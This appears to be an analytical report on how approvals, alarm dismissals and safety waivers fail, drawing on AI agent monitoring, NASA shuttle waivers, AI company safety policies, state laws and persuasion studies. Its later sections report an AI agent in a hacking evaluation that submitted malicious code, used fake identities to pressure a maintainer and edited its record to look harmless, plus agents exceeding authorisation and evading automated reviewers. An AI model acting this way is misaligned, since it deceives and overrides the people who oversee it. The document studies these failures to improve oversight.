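Low base rates don't explain these mistakes very well. If 10% of environments are flawed and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, two-thirds of its flags are real, so a reviewer who dismissed them all would usually be wrong. Workload is a more likely cause, perhaps along with loose criteria for what counts as a false positive. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects the people who build the environments to help make the monitors more precise. These builders know the tasks best, but they also have an interest in keeping them in use,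 so they shouldn't dismiss the flags themselves.

Wrongly dismissing an alarm about a training task can do more damage than wrongly dismissing one about a single command, because the model may practise on the flawed task thousands of times. To see how much, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack outside systems to complete a task, while the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better. The company suspects that its imperfect quality control contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

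### Making fewer and better decisions

The surest way to help reviewers is to ask them less often. Claude Code skips its automated reviewer for actions that can't change the system, such as reading a file, and for edits inside the project folder, which people can inspect and undo. Human approvals should probably work the same way, so that people can focus on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect somebody else's work.

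Requests should also describe consequences. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" of a project, and it set out to delete branches on the shared server. A tired user who saw only the command would probably approve it. A better prompt would read, "Delete 14 branches that other people can use. You asked for a clean-up but did not mention the shared server." The approval software should work out the consequences itself as far as possible, because the agent's description may reflect the same misunderstanding as its command.

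A company can also combine many requests into one plan, which people are more likely to read. But approving the plan approves every step in it, including any that the agent adds later unless the software blocks them. The plan should therefore list what the agent may change, and any other change should require a new request.

Stricter grounds for dismissal address the error of 27 June. A written rule could reject "It's only the evaluation" as a reason when the flagged activity goes beyond the evaluation's declared targets. The form should require evidence, such as the name of the machine that the agent was allowed to attack, because a menu of ready-made reasons will produce the meaningless answers seen in hospital logs. An extra five minutes on each of 509 flags adds 42 hours a week. Reviewers under that pressure will start to copy and paste, so the company has to reduce false alarms first.

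A second person can also recheck some of the dismissals. Suppose the first reviewer dismisses all 509 flags, and a colleague rereads a random 10% and recognises 80% of the real alarms among them. The colleague has about a 53% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first week, and about 95% within a month. She won't catch most of the harmful actions, but the company will learn that its first reviewer isn't reading the flags. She shouldn't know how the first reviewer decided, because people easily defer to a judgment they have already seen, as they do in automation bias.

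Random sampling works less well if wrong dismissals are rare. A company can then add test alarms with known answers, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. With 50 tests among the 509 flags, more than 10% of what reviewers see should be stopped. The tests measure reviewers' attention and probably improve it, because reviewers come to expect real alarms. But the tests have to look real, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and keep ignoring everything else.

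### What changes when software approves

Claude Code's automated reviewer shows how far software can reduce the load. Its first stage is quick and errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. If these rates held in the earlier example, blocks would fall from about 860 to 48, and the share that stopped harmful actions would rise from 1% to 17%.

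But the second stage also released some dangerous actions. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It could also be higher, since these are only the cases that an employee or a later check noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer detected the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. An on-call engineer makes the same kind of mistake by assuming that an evaluation's approval covers whatever its agents do.

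The software reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A person who has worked with an agent all afternoon has read many of its arguments and may be swayed by them. The software also doesn't tire, and can check thousands of actions overnight. The engineer who wanted her agent to run unwatched over the weekend might not have needed an exemption if a false alarm had only required the agent to try again.

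Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The experiment with paid testers suggests that combining human and software reviewers adds little if both look at the same prompt. The software let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. That is about 5%, well below their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, which suggests that people tend to miss the same commands as the software. People would probably add more by judging the plan, or by deciding whether the agent should have access to a production database at all.

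An automated reviewer's mistakes also spread further than a careless human's, because a blind spot in the software affects every agent it checks at once rather than a single reviewer's queue. A company should therefore test each new version on known cases before putting it into use, and have people keep reading a sample of what it approves.

It also becomes less clear who is responsible. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably do all three. A click on "approve" at least records who approved an action, but that record means little if the person approved 97% of requests without reading them. When review is automated, the most useful person to identify is whoever set the rules. Organisations that use Claude Code can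 tell the automated reviewer which systems to trust and which exceptions to allow. An administrator who adds an exception exempts every agent under those settings, so the log should record who added it and why.

Anthropic accepts that someone who carefully reads each request may lose protection by switching to automated review, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is sound as long as such changes are rare. Someone who has to approve fifty a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

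## Waiving safety requirements and audits

Waiving a requirement takes longer than dismissing an alarm, because someone has to write down which requirement will go unmet and why, and a manager has to sign it. This paperwork doesn't guarantee safety, though it should make waivers the safest kind of exception. NASA had plenty of it before losing two space shuttles.

### Challenger and the waived launch constraint

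The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The designers had assumed that gas would never damage these rings, but engineers found a damaged one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more after later flights.

In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part without a reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle, according to the 1986 report of a presidential commission led by William Rogers. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so in 1983 the agency waived that requirement for the joint. In April 1985, gas got past the first ring in a similar joint and eroded the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then placed a launch constraint on later flights, meaning none should launch until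 someone fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last. The senior officials who approved that launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The commission found that NASA's system did not require managers at every level to consider them.

Six safe flights were weak evidence for another waiver, although each landing seemed to support the next one. If the joint had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle on every flight, six flights would still all end safely 53% of the time. NASA also argued that the worst erosion had gone only a third of the way to the centre of a ring, which gave a "safety factor" of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected this in an appendix to the report because the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. Any erosion meant the engineers didn't fully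 understand the joint and couldn't know how much was safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the same records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and she argues that managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular story that they broke them to meet a deadline. After each flight, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. They compared the next case with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. If she is right, telling more managers about the waivers might not have saved *Challenger*, because each waiver came with engineering reasons that most managers would have found convincing.

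### Columbia and the independent authority

*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. The shuttle's requirements didn't allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

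The board also found that 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 parts in the most critical categories, about 77%, had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers, at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years. Nobody could know the waivers' combined risk, because each covered one part and the accidents involved several parts and decisions at once.

The board recommended that NASA take the power to grant waivers away from the shuttle programme. A separate technical authority would own the technical requirements, be the only body that could waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board insisted on direct funding because NASA had set up a new safety office at headquarters after *Challenger*, but safety staff elsewhere still got their budgets from the programmes they were checking.

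NASA created the authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior engineers responsible for particular systems. It soon moved much of this work to the engineering departments of its centres, which were closer to the projects but less independent of them. Under NASA's later rules, a programme manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs the agreement of the authority responsible for it. If lives are at risk, the people taking the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent.

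Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT analysed the new authority in 2005 and warned that it could gradually lose influence, especially if a run of successful flights made its work look unnecessary. They also found that a build-up of waivers is a late warning, because it becomes noticeable only when risk is already high.

An early test came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* because foam could still come off parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they didn't appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, but for the reasons above, that is weak evidence that Griffin was right. Still, the decision was better than those before *Challenger* in one respect, because the head of the agency knew exactly what risk he was accepting and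 was on record as accepting it.

### Waiver powers in government

Governments have written similar powers into their rules for AI. Three of the clearest examples are in the April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) to federal agencies (M-25-21); Article 46 of the EU AI Act; and the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09).

| | Approver | Grounds | Time limit | Who is told |
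|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21: minimum safety practices for high-impact AI | The agency's own chief AI officer | A written finding that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | No fixed end, but the agency must keep the waiver under review | OMB, and the public in summary |
| Article 46: assessment of a high-risk system before use | A national market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons such as public security, life and health, or key infrastructure | Until the assessment is finished, without undue delay | The European Commission and other member states |
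| 3000.09: senior review of an autonomous weapon | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | None stated | No public notice required |

The European rule comes closest to what the Columbia board wanted, because the approver neither builds the system nor wants to use it. The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the waiver only postpones the formal proof. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system first and ask for permission afterwards, as doctors do with patient records. If the authority then refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced, though this may not help someone the police have already arrested because of it.

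The American memorandum leaves the decision to the agency's own chief AI officer, who is also supposed to promote the use of AI there. This is roughly the position Mulloy was in as manager of the boosters. The required reports to OMB reduce this conflict somewhat, since an outsider can see whether one agency grants far more waivers than others.

The Pentagon's directive gives the decision to a much more senior official, the department's second in command, who can't waive the legal review. But "urgent military need" is a broad reason during a war, and a waiver without an end date can outlast the emergency. A department-wide AI strategy of January 2026 also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could make waivers much more routine.

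### Who decides at the AI companies

Leading AI developers have their own frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. The versions compared here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Who may accept the risk and proceed | Who can reverse the decision | Who is told |
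|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy names nobody, except where board and trust approval is needed first | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, then the public through Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board | The board's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body that finds the safety case adequate | The framework names nobody | Government authorities, as an aim, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |

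All three companies let executives or an internal body overrule the safety staff. None has a body like NASA's technical authority, with its own budget and no stake in the release date. The safety staff's own position can also be insecure. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

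Anthropic describes its process in the most detail. Its experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards, they send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. At least 200 employees also get the full report. The officials who launched *Challenger* had not heard the objections to the launch. Under Anthropic's process, people above the approvers will hear about any objections, though usually after the decision.

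The board and the trust must approve a decision in advance only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", meaning the argument that the company's models add little to the risks that other developers impose anyway. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, because a company in a race can always make that argument. But the requirement may also give the two executives a reason to argue that the risk is low in absolute terms, because they could then decide alone.

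Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an especially broad job. The officer approves releases, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it when it is unclear and receives reports of violations. Anthropic offsets this by letting staff choose who receives such reports, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct. Even so, an officer who interprets a requirement narrowly may never need to waive it.

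### Changing the rule instead

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had something like a formal waiver. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards.

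In February 2026 Anthropic removed much of the need for a power to waive safety requirements. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy drops this commitment and turns some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. A company doesn't need a waiver to depart from a recommendation, because it never promised to follow it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them.

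Anthropic has also amended its policy often, publishing five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Two of them revised the threshold for automated AI research. The board approves each change after consulting the trust, so the chief executive can't rewrite the policy alone. The company publishes the new text with a list of differences by the day it takes effect, which makes the process more open than many waivers.

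Some changes look like waivers under the test suggested earlier, because a case was waiting on the outcome. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that models at that level didn't need protection against these insiders. That may well be correct, but the company made the decision shortly before it had to meet the standard.

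There have also been smaller lapses. On a page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) keeps a list from October 2024 of times when it hadn't met the letter of its first policy. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and another lacked the required safety buffer by design. The company judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the testing interval from three months to six, and to the missing buffer by noting the problem in the new policy. Both changes were reasonable in themselves, but they resemble the pattern Vaughan described, in which a departure turns out to be harmless and then becomes the standard.

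OpenAI faced a larger version of this problem in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous abilities, and the April 2025 text called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified safeguards. In August, evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company had paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and begun to rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links its new safeguards to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards.

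These events support two opposite conclusions. A written threshold seems to have helped stop work that was worth a lot of money. But the company was also rewriting the document with a model waiting, so it could decide what the threshold would require. The rewrite may make the rules stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which is earlier than most rules apply.

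In November, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its automated research threshold. It had already revised the threshold twice, and a cynic would have expected it to keep finding reasons why it hadn't crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic bases its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, with some uncertainty, that this model didn't meet the threshold.

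Zinner points out that both can be true, since one concerns a model and the other the company's research. But the difference could matter, because the policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits important information. Whether the November announcement triggers that requirement for a report on current models depends on how the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to interpret the policy, reads it.

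### What outside reviewers can see and publish

An outside reviewer can check whether executives had good reasons to proceed. How useful the review is depends on what the reviewer may see, what the company can remove from the review, and whether anyone has to wait for it before proceeding.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the reasoning weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was useful, but it existed only because Anthropic had released the model before the review was finished.

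In May, METR (2026) published a more critical assessment of another report, finding that its section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. So reviewers can publicly and clearly disagree with the company that gave them access.

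Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could redact or veto what they wrote. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

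Anthropic deserves credit for letting this appear, but the veto still makes such reviews harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers examine ten companies and find serious faults at three, two of which block publication. The public then sees eight reviews, one of them critical, and concludes that about 13% of companies have serious faults, when the true figure is 30%. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many reviews were never published.

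A company may be able to influence an audit without having a veto. An earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, let each of the participating companies withdraw silently. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relationships with companies affected the pilot's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. Few organisations would admit this so openly, but others in the same position probably feel the same pressure.

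The terms of METR's access improved in the autumn. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as staff do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

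That disagreement shows why the timing of outside review matters. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer gets a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, but executives have already approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside review before the board's review, and may later require this. Until then, outside reviewers can criticise a decision to proceed but cannot delay it.

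The policy handles the choice of reviewer well. The trust must approve the reviewer, the people involved can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their organisation's success shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies. The trust can also request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can declare a report significantly redacted, so an executive can't avoid a compulsory review by disagreeing with the others.

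### What state laws require

Three American states have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

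Both laws depend heavily on what developers choose to report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that neither gives the state a way to verify the reports independently. Developers send summaries rather than the underlying test data. The laws cover models used "extensively" within a company, but don't define the word. California protects employees who report problems, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's act. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that an executive waived a test, so this protection could matter more than a shorter deadline.

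Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors would have a good chance of finding a waiver that the company had recorded, though perhaps a year after the model's release.

SB 53 doesn't separately require developers to disclose a waiver. If a developer's framework forbids releasing a model without a certain safeguard, releasing it anyway breaks the law. If the framework allows the chief executive to accept the remaining risk, the same release is legal, and the company may not have to tell anyone how it made the decision unless an incident follows. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write flexible frameworks. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal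 duties, so a departure from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily violate the law.

California is stricter about rule changes. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn more about a company that changes its rule than about one that keeps a strict-looking rule and uses an exception that the rule allows. A simple amendment would fix this by requiring developers to disclose, within the same 30 days, any decision to proceed without a safeguard that the framework would normally require.

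### Auditing waivers from inside

Internal auditors could look for undisclosed waivers sooner than the state can. They work for the company but report to its board, so they can help guard against the risk that financial auditors call management override. Gomez and colleagues connect this role to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management works.

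When a company chooses its auditors, it has to weigh secrecy against independence. Its own employees can see model weights and security plans with less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the executives they audit. This problem may be worse in a company still led by its founders. An outside firm is more independent but may not get to see the most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour mixed teams, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The company can keep sensitive documents in a closed room or give the auditors access for a limited time.

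Annual audits would often be too slow. Major models come out about every 110 days, by the estimate the researchers cite. A waiver would wait six months on average for an annual audit, and by then the company will probably have released one or two more models, perhaps with the same waiver. Auditing all the company's controls every month would be expensive, but a list of waivers is short. An auditor could read each new waiver within a week and ask whether the reason was specific, whether the approver had heard the objections, and whether the company had granted the same waiver before, which would have been the most useful question to ask Mulloy.

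### Flexible or binding rules

Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that it can't make the world safe by pausing on its own. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic also argues that its old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it.

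To make the second argument more precise, suppose that under a strict rule a company admits the danger in only 30% of the cases where a model is dangerous, but then removes all the risk. Under a flexible rule, it admits the danger in 90% of those cases and removes half the risk. The strict rule removes 30% of the total risk and the flexible one 45%. But if the company removes only a quarter of the risk it admits under the flexible rule, that rule removes about 23% of the total, and the strict rule is better. Candour helps only if the company then reduces the risk, or if its admission leads others to act.

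Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they were less worried than others, because the old commitment had always had an escape clause and they already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. Their overall view became more positive mainly because the new policy also introduced Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. These make the company more transparent, though both still rely largely on self-reporting. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep.

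Case-by-case judgment is probably right for promises that a company makes alone, but the space shuttle gives a serious reason not to trust it in general. NASA had capable engineers, written reasons for its waivers, and no competitor about to launch a more dangerous shuttle, yet it gradually came to accept faults that killed fourteen people. Pressure to grant a waiver is greatest when a rule becomes burdensome, which is also when the approver's judgment is least reliable. An AI company under commercial pressure, with models that change several times a year, seems more exposed to the same failure than NASA was.

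The argument about competitors is also much weaker if the rule binds everyone. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. Amodei, its chief executive, has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A national law wouldn't bind developers in other countries, so Amodei also wants international coordination.

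Legislators can't easily write the technical rules in advance. The threshold for automated research needed two corrections in four months, and a statute containing the first wording would have been hard to amend. Procedural rules stay useful much longer. A law can specify who must approve a waiver, when it ends and how soon the public must be told, without predicting what the next model will be able to do. These duties would also barely slow a company in a race, because getting a board's signature or publishing a page of reasons takes far less time than training a model. Developers have good reasons to want flexible safety standards, but those reasons don't justify letting the executives responsible for a release date waive the standards on their own.

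## Approvers who are deceived, pressured or corrupt

A rule about who must approve a waiver helps only if that person knows what she is approving, is free to refuse, and wants the rule to work. Suppose the on-call engineer turns off an agent's blocking monitor late on Saturday and says the head of safety phoned and told her to. The audit log would look the same if the caller was an impostor, if the head of safety really did call and the engineer thought the order was wrong but feared for her job, or if nobody called and someone outside the company was paying her.

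Deception, pressure and corruption need different remedies. An approver who is told by phone to grant an exception can expose an impostor by calling the head of safety back on the number in the company directory, but a real boss will repeat the order. Protection against dismissal makes it easier for her to refuse that order, but it won't help her recognise an impostor. Neither measure stops a corrupt approver. A company that responds to every bad approval with more training is treating them all as honest mistakes, like those of a reviewer worn down by false alarms.

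### Impostors and help desks

Help desks routinely grant exceptions. A company may require a password and a second proof of identity to log in, but employees lose both, and the help desk lets them back in. This makes its staff approvers, though few companies think of them that way. Their managers often judge them on how quickly they solve callers' problems.

In July 2020 a group led by a 17-year-old phoned Twitter employees and pretended to be from the company's IT department. According to the *Twitter Investigation Report* (2020) by New York's Department of Financial Services, the callers offered help with remote-login problems, which were common because staff had recently started working from home. Some employees gave away their passwords and approved the extra login check that followed. The first employee they fooled couldn't change customers' accounts, so the attackers used that employee's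 access to learn more about the company's systems, then targeted employees who could change them. They took over accounts belonging to Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others, and used them to advertise a bitcoin scam that brought in about $118,000.

More than 1,000 Twitter employees had access to the internal tools involved, and the attackers needed only a few of those employees. The company had also been without a chief information security officer for seven months. It later gave fewer people access, even though this slowed some work.

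In September 2023, attackers reportedly phoned the help desk of the casino company MGM Resorts and posed as an employee. MGM estimated that the attack cost it about $100 million in earnings. The British retailer Marks and Spencer suffered a similar attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used a sophisticated impersonation that also involved another company, and press reports said they had deceived a help desk. Marks and Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit.

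Calling back on a known number is cheap compared with losses of this size. If one reset request in 10,000 comes from an impostor, and one successful impostor in a hundred causes $100 million of damage, each unchecked reset carries an expected loss of $100. A four-minute callback costs a few dollars of staff time. Many companies still skip it, probably because they see its cost every day and the loss may never happen.

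An attacker can also impersonate the approver. Ditz and colleagues point out that if someone steals an overseer's credentials, the system will attribute the intruder's actions to the overseer. They add that an AI agent with access to badly secured tools might look for credentials itself. A callback doesn't help here, because no conversation takes place. Hardware keys and an alert to the approver whenever her account grants an exception help more.

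A deceiver can also fake agreement among several people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. He had been suspicious of the first message, but seeing familiar colleagues on the call reassured him, and he transferred about $25 million. Agreement among several people is no stronger evidence than one person's word if they all reach the approver through a channel that the requester controls.

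### An AI system that invented its own supporters

In July 2026 an AI model tried to get an approval in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks, with internet access enabled and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

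In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, where maintainers approve or reject changes. The agent researched the maintainers and created several fake identities, which it used to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

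Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the rules. That doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through people's vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

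Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%. The incident shows that a model can try to manipulate an approver without anyone suggesting it. The 21% figure is a poor guide to how often a model would do this at work, because the runs all came from one evaluation under unusual conditions and most of the actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort.

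The model's own reasoning would have been a poor guide for an approver. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. An approver who asks such an agent whether its plan is safe may therefore get a correct answer that doesn't affect what the agent then does, or a sincere-sounding explanation that is wrong. She needs evidence that the agent can't edit, such as the network's list of which machines belong to the exercise.

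### How persuasive models are

The maintainer's decision was easy in one respect, because he could inspect the code. The decision is harder when a requester argues well about something the approver can't check. Several controlled experiments have measured how well AI models argue in such cases.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the opponent's odds of agreeing more after the debate were 81% higher than against a human. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 26% to 161%. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over people.

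*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports a quiz experiment with 1,242 participants that comes closer to the situation of an approver facing a dishonest requester. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader argued for a particular answer over chat. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers followed the model 46% of the time and the human 35% of the time. The model's advantage was smaller when it argued for correct answers.

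*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), the largest of these studies, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. The version the researchers optimised most heavily moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models persuaded best when they filled their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. An approver with ten minutes to decide can't check thirty claims, so she would do better to ask for the two or three on which the request depends.

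Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would act on a message by emailing 101 volunteers, split into four groups. When the volunteers received personalised phishing emails written by AI, 54% clicked on the link, the same rate as for those written by human experts. Only 12% clicked on the links in generic junk emails. Because the groups were small, the true rate for AI could easily be 35% or 70%.

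None of these participants was a trained approver. They had no written criteria, no colleague to consult and no responsibility for what followed. An approver can refuse whenever she is unsure, but a quiz participant who doesn't know the answer has good reason to defer to someone who seems to. Approvers could also be more vulnerable than the participants, because they may work with the same agent for months and come to trust it, and because the models in these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026. Expertise may not be enough to protect them, since radiologists also followed wrong AI suggestions. The missing experiment would use real security staff, realistic requests and a written policy. It would be fairly easy to run, and AI developers are well placed to do it.

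In the earlier calculation, each improper request had a 2% chance of success, so fifty independent requests had a 64% chance of at least one success. If an AI requester increases the odds by the 81% that Salvi and colleagues found, each request has about a 3.6% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in fifty rises to 84%. The number of attempts matters more than the requester's persuasiveness, and a company can limit attempts without making its approvers harder to persuade.

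### Rank and deadlines

An approver who isn't deceived may still give in to pressure. In an experiment Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a man who said he was a doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses at night and ordered twice the maximum dose on a medicine's label. None of them knew him, and hospital policy didn't allow such orders by phone. All but one started to carry out the order before an observer stopped them.

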